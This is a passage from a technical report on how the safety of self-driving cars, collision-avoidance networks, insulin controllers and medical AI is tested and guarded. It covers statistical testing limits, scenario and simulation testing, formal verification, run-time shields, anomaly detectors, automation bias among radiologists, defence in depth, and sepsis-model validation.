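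There is reason to discard the miles driven before an update, even though most updates are meant to make the system safer, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. The larger networks that suddenly began blocking the ramp are a further reason for caution.

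Developers can keep some of the old evidence when the software changes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning might hold the overall failure rate roughly steady while the learned software around it changes. They call this a first approximation, because changing the learned software also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. They treat the failure rate after a major retraining as a new unknown related to the old one.

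The value of the old evidence then depends on how the two failure rates are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the software stays the same and the season changes. An assessor is 90% sure that a car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to claim fewer than one failure per 1,000 driving situations. For this claim, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for as much as about 120 in summer. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot settle whether the car is more likely to fail in summer.

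That exchange rate should not be applied to software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. Weather records can support the claim that summer is easier than winter, but the company would need some other reason to be 90% sure that a retrained network is no worse than the old one, and finding that reason is the main difficulty.

### When the required failure rate is one in a billion

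Aviation engineers met these limits decades before self-driving cars. Rules for civil airliners called for some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a system would have roughly a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

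Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

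A common shortcut was to plot how reliability improved as programmers removed bugs and to extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. On the fitted line, the program would reach the required reliability after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bug would be so rare that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. Even if the trend held that far, the method would save much too little time over plain testing to be practical.

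Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in 100 million. Experiments found that separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Measuring how often both fail would require enough tests to detect a rate of one in 100 million, and the second version was meant to avoid that much testing. The same objection applies to any safety case that multiplies the failure rates of a driving system and its run-time monitor.

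Littlewood and Strigini also put the argument in terms of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Testers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more. Anyone who draws a stronger conclusion from a short test is relying mostly on what they believed before it.

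None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier basic message but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and a small protection program allows much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

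The narrow systems in this report also differ in how quickly they can be tested. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, whereas an insulin pump's algorithm runs every five minutes. Suppose a computer can simulate each of the pump's steps in a tenth of a second. By Butler and Finelli's formula, demonstrating the same one-in-a-billion standard would take one computer about 380 years, and a thousand computers less than five months. Running enough tests would then be feasible, but testers would also have to show that the simulated patients resemble real ones and that the program judging each dose is right. Littlewood and Strigini think these become the sources of doubt when many tests can be run quickly.

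### Counting what was known beforehand

Before engineers test a car on public roads, they have already examined its design and run it in simulation. Bayesian statistics lets them include that evidence by starting from a "prior", a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it with the test results. But almost any prior contains unintended assumptions, and when the tests produce few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the estimate.

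Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for less in their 2020 paper. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is below some engineering goal $\epsilon$. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the most pessimistic result. For a run without failures, the number of miles needed to reach confidence $c$ that the rate is below a limit $p$ comes out at about

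$$n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

Suppose the limit is the human death rate, the goal is to be 100 times safer, and the required confidence is 95%. An assessor who is 50% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs about 273 million miles of driving, almost the same as under the rule of three. One who is 90% sure needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. An assessor who is 95% sure beforehand needs no driving at all, because they already have the required confidence.

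If the assessor who was 90% sure then sees one death, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the most pessimistic prior puts the "safe" possibility at the lowest fatal failure rate a car could have, where a death would be almost inconceivable. Zhao and colleagues suggest a lower limit of about one in $10^{15}$ miles, since tyres and engines can fail too. A less cautious prior would require fewer miles, but someone would have to justify it.

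So the method's value depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional means, and on records of how often similarly checked systems turned out to be sound. There is less basis for such a figure for driving software as a whole. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* holds that nobody can expect this software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, so the argument from simple subsystems is harder to apply to its cars.

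The failure records must also be detailed enough to show what kind of failure occurred. A run-time monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by failing to intervene when it should, and the consequences are very different. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log which records only "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Adding the detail is difficult because, if the monitor brakes and no collision follows, analysts cannot tell from the log alone whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

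### Testing chosen situations instead of miles

Scenario-based testing puts a self-driving car in situations that testers have chosen, such as a vehicle cutting in or a child stepping off the kerb, usually in simulation or on a test track. Car makers favour it because it's much cheaper than driving hundreds of millions of miles, most of which are uneventful.

Whether scenario-based testing finds more of the important faults than random testing depends on which types of situation the faults occur in. Suppose testers divide driving into 100 types of situation and run 100 tests of each, and a fault appears in 1% of the situations of one type. These tests have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up one in 10,000 situations in ordinary driving, 10,000 tests drawn at random would include it about once and have about a 1% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up a fifth of ordinary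 driving, the random tests would include it about 2,000 times and almost certainly find the fault. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, prove the general version of this comparison and conclude that neither method is always better.

The faults that only scenario testing finds may also matter less than those found by road testing, which tends to find the faults that drivers will meet most often. A study of large IBM systems found many bugs that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester could fix dozens of bugs this rare and barely change the number of accidents.

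To get from scenario results to a residual rate, a tester needs

$$\theta=\sum_i \theta_i\,w_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in situations of type $i$ and $w_i$ is how often that type occurs in real driving. Scenario tests can estimate $\theta_i$. The weights have to come from records of ordinary traffic, and they change with roadworks, seasons and new cities. A company that reports passing 10,000 scenarios has given no residual rate unless it also supplies the weights. And a type of situation that nobody thought of has no term in the sum.

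Testing in simulation raises the question of whether failures in the simulator match failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues proposed a direct check in 2025. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator must give them 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. They get only 83%, so it fails. After an improvement, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%) and passes.

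This works for near misses because there are plenty of them. Fatal crashes are so rare that 500 real situations would almost certainly contain none, so a simulator that never produced one would appear to match perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept this and say that trust in the simulator must then come partly from the quality of its physics and its construction. They also point out that leaving out a real hazard, which could kill someone, is a more serious error than simulating an impossible crash, which wastes an engineer's time.

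Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposed methods for reducing road testing and tried to fit each into the international safety standard ISO 21448. They considered automatic emergency braking, a much simpler system than a robotaxi. Their criterion, taken from an example in the standard, was that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers hit the car in front. Even for this simpler system, every method had gaps in its argument or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The negative finding is more credible because the work had funding from a division of Continental, a supplier with an interest in reducing road testing.

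### An outside test of Autoware

In October 2026 a team led from the University of Michigan published a full-scale attempt at this kind of assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results for Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. The team treated Autoware as a black box, using no knowledge of its code to design the tests.

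One half of the assessment resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, each with 33 to 99 test cases at low, medium and high risk. The team ran every case three times in simulation, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six skills, including following another car, obeying traffic lights and responding to pedestrians on a crosswalk. It failed the other eight by very different margins.

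| Situation | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into Autoware's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into the roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 3% |
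| Autoware turns left without a protected signal | 91 | 3% |

The count "six out of 14" therefore groups a system that usually hits the pedestrian with one that collides in 3% of left turns. The passes are also less conclusive than they look. Autoware had no collisions in 50 crosswalk cases, but even if those cases were independent draws, its collision rate in similar situations could still be up to 6% by the rule of three.

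The other half of the assessment estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove laps of a simulated test track with urban streets, traffic lights and roundabouts, among simulated human drivers. Crashes in realistic traffic are so rare that the team made the other drivers do dangerous things more often, then corrected for it. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a traffic situation in real life, $Q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, and $I(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then

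$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

If a simulation makes drivers who run red lights 1,000 times more common, a crash with one of them thus counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right average as long as $P$ describes real traffic correctly and the simulation can produce every kind of crash that real traffic can. In its ordinary mode, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is a good match, but it only covers how people drive around each other, not around a hesitant self-driving car.

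After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The team gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of camera and lidar data, so none of the crashes came from errors of vision. Autoware might have done worse with real sensors.

The laps also exposed three problems that the team had not been looking for. First, in a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a test of a single manoeuvre could easily have missed it. The developers fixed it after the team reported it. Second, when Autoware had right of way, it reacted to aggressive drivers only once they were in its path, and crashed as a result. Third, it stopped in the middle of a left turn on green to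 let a crossing car through, because its prediction software did not account for the red light facing that car.

Of the three faults, only the roundabout one fits the usual idea of a hidden bug. Autoware was legally in the right when it held its course, so its behaviour met one reasonable specification even though it caused crashes. Autoware's manual already listed the traffic-light problem as a known limitation. The testers found all three faults without being told about them, which is a success for the method, but a fault they call "unknown" may already be known to the developers.

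Autoware's crash rate cannot be used to estimate a commercial fleet's. Liu and colleagues say that its performance may not match systems like Waymo's. At Autoware's rate, 200 million miles of driving would produce about 600,000 crashes, too many for any company to have unnoticed. A commercial robotaxi also has its own sensors, detailed maps, approved area and remote staff, which this test did not cover. Researchers could apply the method to a company's software if the company agreed. The team also tested a Tesla running its driver-assistance software on a real track, and it passed all ten cases, a result compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

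### Proof, and the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, including those no tester would try, but Littlewood and Strigini gave two reasons in 1993 why it can't completely rule out rare failures. A proof can contain mistakes, although better tools make them less likely. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real system may differ from that description. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

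ACAS X, a family of programs that advise aircraft how to avoid one another, is the best-studied example among narrow AI systems. Its designers used a computer to calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, with a penalty for collisions and smaller penalties for needless alerts. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network receives the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft and scores five options: do nothing, or turn gently or sharply to the left or right.

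Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each network has 300 artificial neurons that output zero or their input, whichever is larger. If every neuron's state were fixed, the network would be a linear formula that standard methods can handle. But 300 neurons with two states each allow about $10^{90}$ combinations. Reluplex starts with loose constraints and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, which makes many of the problems manageable.

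Reluplex proved, among other properties, that a particular network always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The proof covers all of the infinitely many combinations of input values in the stated ranges. Reluplex also found violations. For example, when the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advice had been a gentle left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or give no advice, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Random testing might have missed that input for a very long time.

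Even if the sharp-right property holds, the aircraft could still collide. The property covers only one piece of advice at one moment, from one of 45 networks. The drone then turns, the other aircraft moves, and the networks give new advice based on the new positions. All of these steps affect whether the aircraft collide, so a proof that they won't has to cover the networks and aircraft together, as a "closed loop".

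Stress testing examines whole encounters without trying to prove anything. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype of the ACAS X version for crewed aircraft, which uses tables and gives advice to climb or descend. A learning program controlled the chance events in a flight simulator and received a reward for bringing the aircraft dangerously close, with a larger reward for doing so through likelier events. It found near-collisions in the simulator, giving engineers a set of plausible encounters to study. Because the program searches for failures, the number it finds is not a failure rate. Finding none would not prove that the system is safe.

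Bak and Tran (2022) carried out a closed-loop analysis of the neural networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They divided the possible positions and headings into cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could lead to them. If no path had led back to a safe starting point, this would have proved the system safe. Where coarse cells allowed such a path, they made the cells smaller, and they eventually found encounters in which the original networks steered the drone into a collision.

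Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with its advice, ideal turns and another aircraft that only flies straight. A proof of safety under those assumptions would not have covered noisy sensors or another aircraft that turns. The collisions are harder to dismiss because they occurred even under these favourable conditions. However, the system was an early research prototype, so the collisions do not show that the table-based ACAS X has the same fault.

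## Experiments on how many errors the guardrails catch

Testing and proof don't remove every fault before a system goes into use, so designers rely on guardrails to catch errors as they happen. Researchers have measured how well two kinds of guardrail work, run-time monitors and human supervisors. Most of the experiments on monitors took place in simulators, and most of those on human supervisors were in radiology.

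### How a safety shield works

A safety shield is a run-time monitor that can replace an action. The main system proposes an action and the shield uses a model of the surroundings to predict the result. If the risk is too high, the shield substitutes a safer action. In the simplest version, a program calculates the risk of every action in every situation beforehand, and the shield then allows only

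$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\Pr(\text{violation}\mid s,a)\le\delta\}$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ an action and $\delta$ the risk that the designers accept. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. With $\delta$ set at 1% or 0.1%, a few violations remained. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable score but kept committing violations throughout training.

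Driving involves too many situations to list, so driving shields use simpler rules or learned estimates. In the highway-merging experiments of *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield replaces a proposed action only if that action would bring the vehicle closer than a minimum distance to others. It then picks the available action with the lowest predicted risk. The experiments count near misses because collisions are too rare in short simulations, so they don't directly measure how many collisions the shield prevents.

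*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tests a shield for cars joining a line of automated vehicles. The shield allows a lane change only if the car is at least two seconds from hitting anything at current speeds. With this shield, the best learning algorithm joined the line in at least 96.8% of attempts in dense traffic. An earlier method avoided all collisions but completed only 75% to 88% of its lane changes. The two set-ups differ, so this comparison is only rough.

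A shield can also learn which actions are dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a simulated car has to avoid a military zone at all times and a school during school hours. A shield that learned while the car was driving cut violations by 83% to 87% compared with the two unshielded methods that also solved the task reliably. A shield trained beforehand brought violations close to zero, which suggests that many of the remaining violations happened while the first shield was still learning.

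### Traffic signals that cannot break the rules

A shield can block every violation if its designers know the rules exactly. American traffic signals follow rules about minimum green times and which green light may follow which. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signal controllers in a simulator without these rules, then ran them in a second simulator that enforced them. At single intersections, unshielded controllers requested between 79 and 258 illegal changes per run. Shielded controllers requested none, because the shield removes illegal options before the controller chooses.

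None of the illegal requests produced a dangerous signal. The second simulator ignored them and kept the current light, so the harm was delay. In the worst case, the average journey through one intersection rose from about two minutes to 31 minutes. Retraining the controller on randomly varied rules cut this to 160 seconds, and adding the shield cut it further to 150 seconds, so most of the improvement came from retraining.

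The shield sometimes made traffic worse. Al Rafi and colleagues' main results allow 60 comparisons between shielded and unshielded controllers with the same retraining. Journeys were shorter with the shield in 36 cases, the same to the nearest second in 11 and longer in 13. In one network of 16 intersections, the average journey took 156 seconds without the shield and 225 with it. The shield guarantees that the controller picks a legal option, but the legal option the controller ranks highest may still be poor.

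### Insulin shields and unfamiliar patients

Insulin dosing is harder to shield because the shield has to predict how a particular body will respond. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Each controller trained on one simulated patient and then recommended insulin doses and meals for patients it had not met. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of "time in range", the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. (The eighth was bad from the start, at 37%.)

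The shield forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each of the controller's preferred doses and marks down any dose that would take it too low or too high. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends sugar, whatever the forecast. With one of the better algorithms, time in range rose from 79% to 93% for type 2 patients with a pump, or about 3.4 more hours a day, and from 78% to 86% for type 1 patients. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range improved, but glucose swung more widely under three of the algorithms.

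Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Low glucose starts at 70 mg/dL, and the shield uses a stricter limit of 80 to allow for forecasting errors. If the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$\Pr(\text{glucose stays at or above }70)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for any dose the shield permits. There are twelve two-hour windows in a day, so even an $\alpha$ of 1% allows up to a 12% chance of a low on any given day. The shield they tested is also weaker than the one in the proof. It makes risky doses less likely but does not forbid them, and it stops forecasting when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL because it had over-reacted to noise there. That range includes the point at which glucose becomes dangerously low.

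A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse than it was with no shield. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which pushed glucose back up. The simplest guardrails on real pumps only pause insulin and could not start this cycle, so the result is not evidence against them. The fixed rules did better than the forecasting shield when the controller was very poor, because the forecasting shield still depends partly on how the controller ranks possible actions.

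### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another type of monitor learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. A common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for data like its training examples, so a large reconstruction error suggests the input is unfamiliar. Designers set the error threshold that triggers a warning. A lower threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms.

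*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compared a detector of this type with three other monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The detector learned from crash-free moments in simulated driving. Two of the other monitors used simple rules, one based on time to collision and one on safe distances. The third was the paper's own crash predictor, which learned from both crashes and safe driving.

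The researchers used separate data to set the monitors to flag about 5% or 1% of safe moments, at 20 moments per second. At a simulated intersection, 99 of 132 test runs ended in a crash. The following counts of runs with at least one warning are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Monitor | Target for false alarms | Crashes with a warning (of 99) | Crash-free runs with a warning (of 33) |
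|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 5% | 99 | 33 |
| Time to collision | 1% | 74 | 29 |
| Safe distances | 5% or 1% | 32 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar input | 5% | 82 | 32 |
| Unfamiliar input | 1% | 50 | 13 |
| Crash predictor | 5% | 98 | 26 |
| Crash predictor | 1% | 64 | 4 |

At the looser setting, the time-to-collision rule caught every crash only because it gave a warning in every run. At 20 moments per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% averages one false warning a second. The crash predictor was clearly the best of the four, and its typical warning came 2.8 seconds before impact, compared with 1.1 seconds for the time-to-collision rule. However, when it was set to avoid most false alarms, it missed about a third of the crashes.

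The monitors did worse on a simulated highway where other cars cut in. At the looser setting, the unfamiliar-input detector warned in 24 of the 25 crashes but also in all 50 crash-free runs. The crash predictor warned in all 25 crashes and in 42 of the 50 crash-free runs. It had learned to flag only the last three seconds before impact, but its first warning typically came 4.2 seconds before, so some of these detections may have been luck.

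Unfamiliar input is an imperfect sign of danger. A strange-looking lorry may be harmless, and Cheng and colleagues point out that small errors can build up across a car's perception, planning and control software even when no single input looks abnormal. Further training can improve monitors. At the looser setting, the share of dangerous moments that the crash predictor flagged at the intersection rose from 65% to 75% after six extra hours of simulation aimed at its mistakes.

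### Radiologists who see a wrong answer

A human supervisor can recognise problems that no programmer anticipated, but is also prone to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

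When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy was 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones.

The experiment does not show how much of this error the suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, has a similar problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes the trainee would have made alone.

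A smaller study from July 2026 includes the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The readers typically caught 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when readers used the tool, which fits with them examining the images less carefully.

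The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. Of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had flagged, readers cleared 21% alone and 39% with the tool. The tool attached a score to each warning, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. In one healthy case, where the tool's highest score was 35%, the number of readers who marked a false finding fell from six to two. Every reader used the tool in the second round, so a change in their habits between rounds could also have contributed.

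Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond mammograms. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. But doctors who change an answer after seeing the AI's are not always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainees sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

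### Aircraft identification and trust in AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military setting, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more.

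The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained crew would accept a false target. Investigators of real accidents have also raised concerns about Patriot crews' trust in automation, however. The experiment does suggest that a short introduction to an AI system could increase overreliance if it builds users' trust faster than their understanding.

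Supervisors can also add errors of their own, as happened when a remote assistant wrongly advised a Waymo car near a school bus.

### The case for defence in depth

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers should place as little trust as possible in learned components. Testing alone cannot show that failures are extremely rare, and nobody understands the inner workings of a large neural network well enough to provide the missing evidence. The paper instead recommends defence in depth, which surrounds the learned component with several layers of protection. At least one layer should be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional means.

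A guard works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back. Even if the AI flying the drone does something bizarre, the guard keeps the drone inside the block, so the argument for safety doesn't depend on the AI.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs to know where the pedestrians are, and that usually requires machine learning. If the guard relies on the main system's detections, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the main system missed. Waymo's validation layer may have this weakness. A guard with its own sensors and software could avoid the shared error, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no way to confirm that the guard and the main system would fail independently. The same problem arises with separately written programs.

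A conventional emergency brake needs a much simpler picture of the road, but it protects against fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side-on collisions at intersections. Braking hard can also be dangerous or disruptive, so an emergency brake that intervenes often would be unpopular even if it were reliable.

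They therefore suggest borrowing a design from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second nudges it back if it approaches a limit, and a third shuts it down. Engineers hold the shutdown system to the highest standard, while the second system makes shutdowns rare. In a car, the second system might change lanes early to avoid an object that the main system had classified as an empty cardboard box. Without it, the emergency brake might detect the obstruction at the last moment and stop the car abruptly.

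*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a small example from a simulated car park with pedestrians, where a shield braked earlier and more gently than the standard emergency brake. The experiment also ran the two together, with the emergency brake taking priority when both were triggered.

The main objection is that each layer adds complexity and can itself cause failures, as the fixed-rule insulin shield did. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and say that engineers need to design the layers together. For example, a driving system that doesn't account for its emergency brake may plan a safe manoeuvre that triggers the brake.

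### Three guardrails and a common cause

Suppose a system has three guardrails and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that one condition, such as fog that blinds every sensor, defeats all three guardrails in 2% of cases. If they miss 10% independently the rest of the time, the share becomes

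$$0.02+0.98\times0.001\approx0.021$$

or about 2%, roughly 20 times as much. Each guardrail alone would look almost the same in a test, missing about 12% of errors instead of 10%.

Adding a fourth guardrail with the same weakness, or making each of the three twice as good, would barely help, because the total can't fall below 2%. But halving the common cause to 1% would cut the total to about 1.1%. Once a system has several reasonable guardrails, designers usually gain more by finding what could make them all fail than by improving any one of them.

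The mammogram study shows a different way for guardrails to lose their independence. When readers worked unaided, they missed 29% of the cancers that the AI tool had missed. When they used the tool, they missed 61%. If the tool missed 10% of all cancers and a radiologist checked every image, the two together would miss 2.9% of cancers at the unaided rate and 6.1% at the rate with the tool. The images were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the increase. Asking the radiologist to record a judgement before seeing the tool's answer might preserve more of the second check's benefit, but it would take extra time.

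### From laboratory detection rates to use in the field

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in ordinary use. Three-quarters of Cheng and colleagues' intersection runs ended in a crash, so 94% of their predictor's warnings at the strict setting were correct. If only one in 100,000 crossings ended in a crash, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 19,000 false warnings for every crash correctly predicted. The real figure would probably be lower, because most crossings are easy, while the crash-free runs were tense encounters. Even so, a company would probably have to raise the warning threshold and accept more missed crashes.

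The AI also made unusually many errors in the human experiments. Its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases in the Dratsch experiment, and the commercial tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in Nottingham. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the Dratsch figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The bias could be weaker or stronger in a real clinic. Radiologists who use a tool every day may learn where it tends to fail, but they may also check less carefully if it is almost always right.

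A detection rate also covers only the errors included in the test. Kwon and colleagues tested their shield on new patients, but they warn that acute stress or a meal not reported to the system could make its forecasts wrong. As with scenario tests, a company can calculate a residual rate from a detection rate only if field records show how often the main system makes each kind of error.

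## Clinical validation studies and trials of medical systems

Hospitals keep some field records that laboratory experiments lack, such as which patients a program flagged and which of them turned out to be ill. Medical researchers rank the types of studies based on these records from weak to strong, and the stronger types can reveal unexpected behaviour that the weaker ones miss.

### From the developer's own test to a randomised trial

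A developer usually begins by testing a model on patients whose records it held back from training. This catches coding errors and models that have memorised their training data. But the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the developer's definition of the illness determines which answers count as correct. If that definition is a poor proxy for the illness, the model can score well by reproducing the definition's errors.

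In external validation, researchers test the finished model on patients from another hospital, usually using old records. This can expose distribution shift, and independent researchers can choose their own definition of the illness. But old records may be tidier than the data a model gets in use. In a prospective study, researchers collect each prediction as the model makes it from the test results available at the time. They also learn how many alerts staff would have to handle.

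None of these studies shows whether patients do better with the model than without it. To test that, researchers need a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or clinics get the model. Any difference between the groups then includes the effects of doctors' responses to the model, such as ignoring correct alerts or trusting wrong ones. Even large trials can miss rare failures, because the rule of three applies to them too.

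### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies items from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

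Researchers usually judge such a model by its "area under the curve", or AUC. If they pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the AUC is the probability that the patient with sepsis has the higher score:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr(\text{score}_{\text{sepsis}}>\text{score}_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 0.63.

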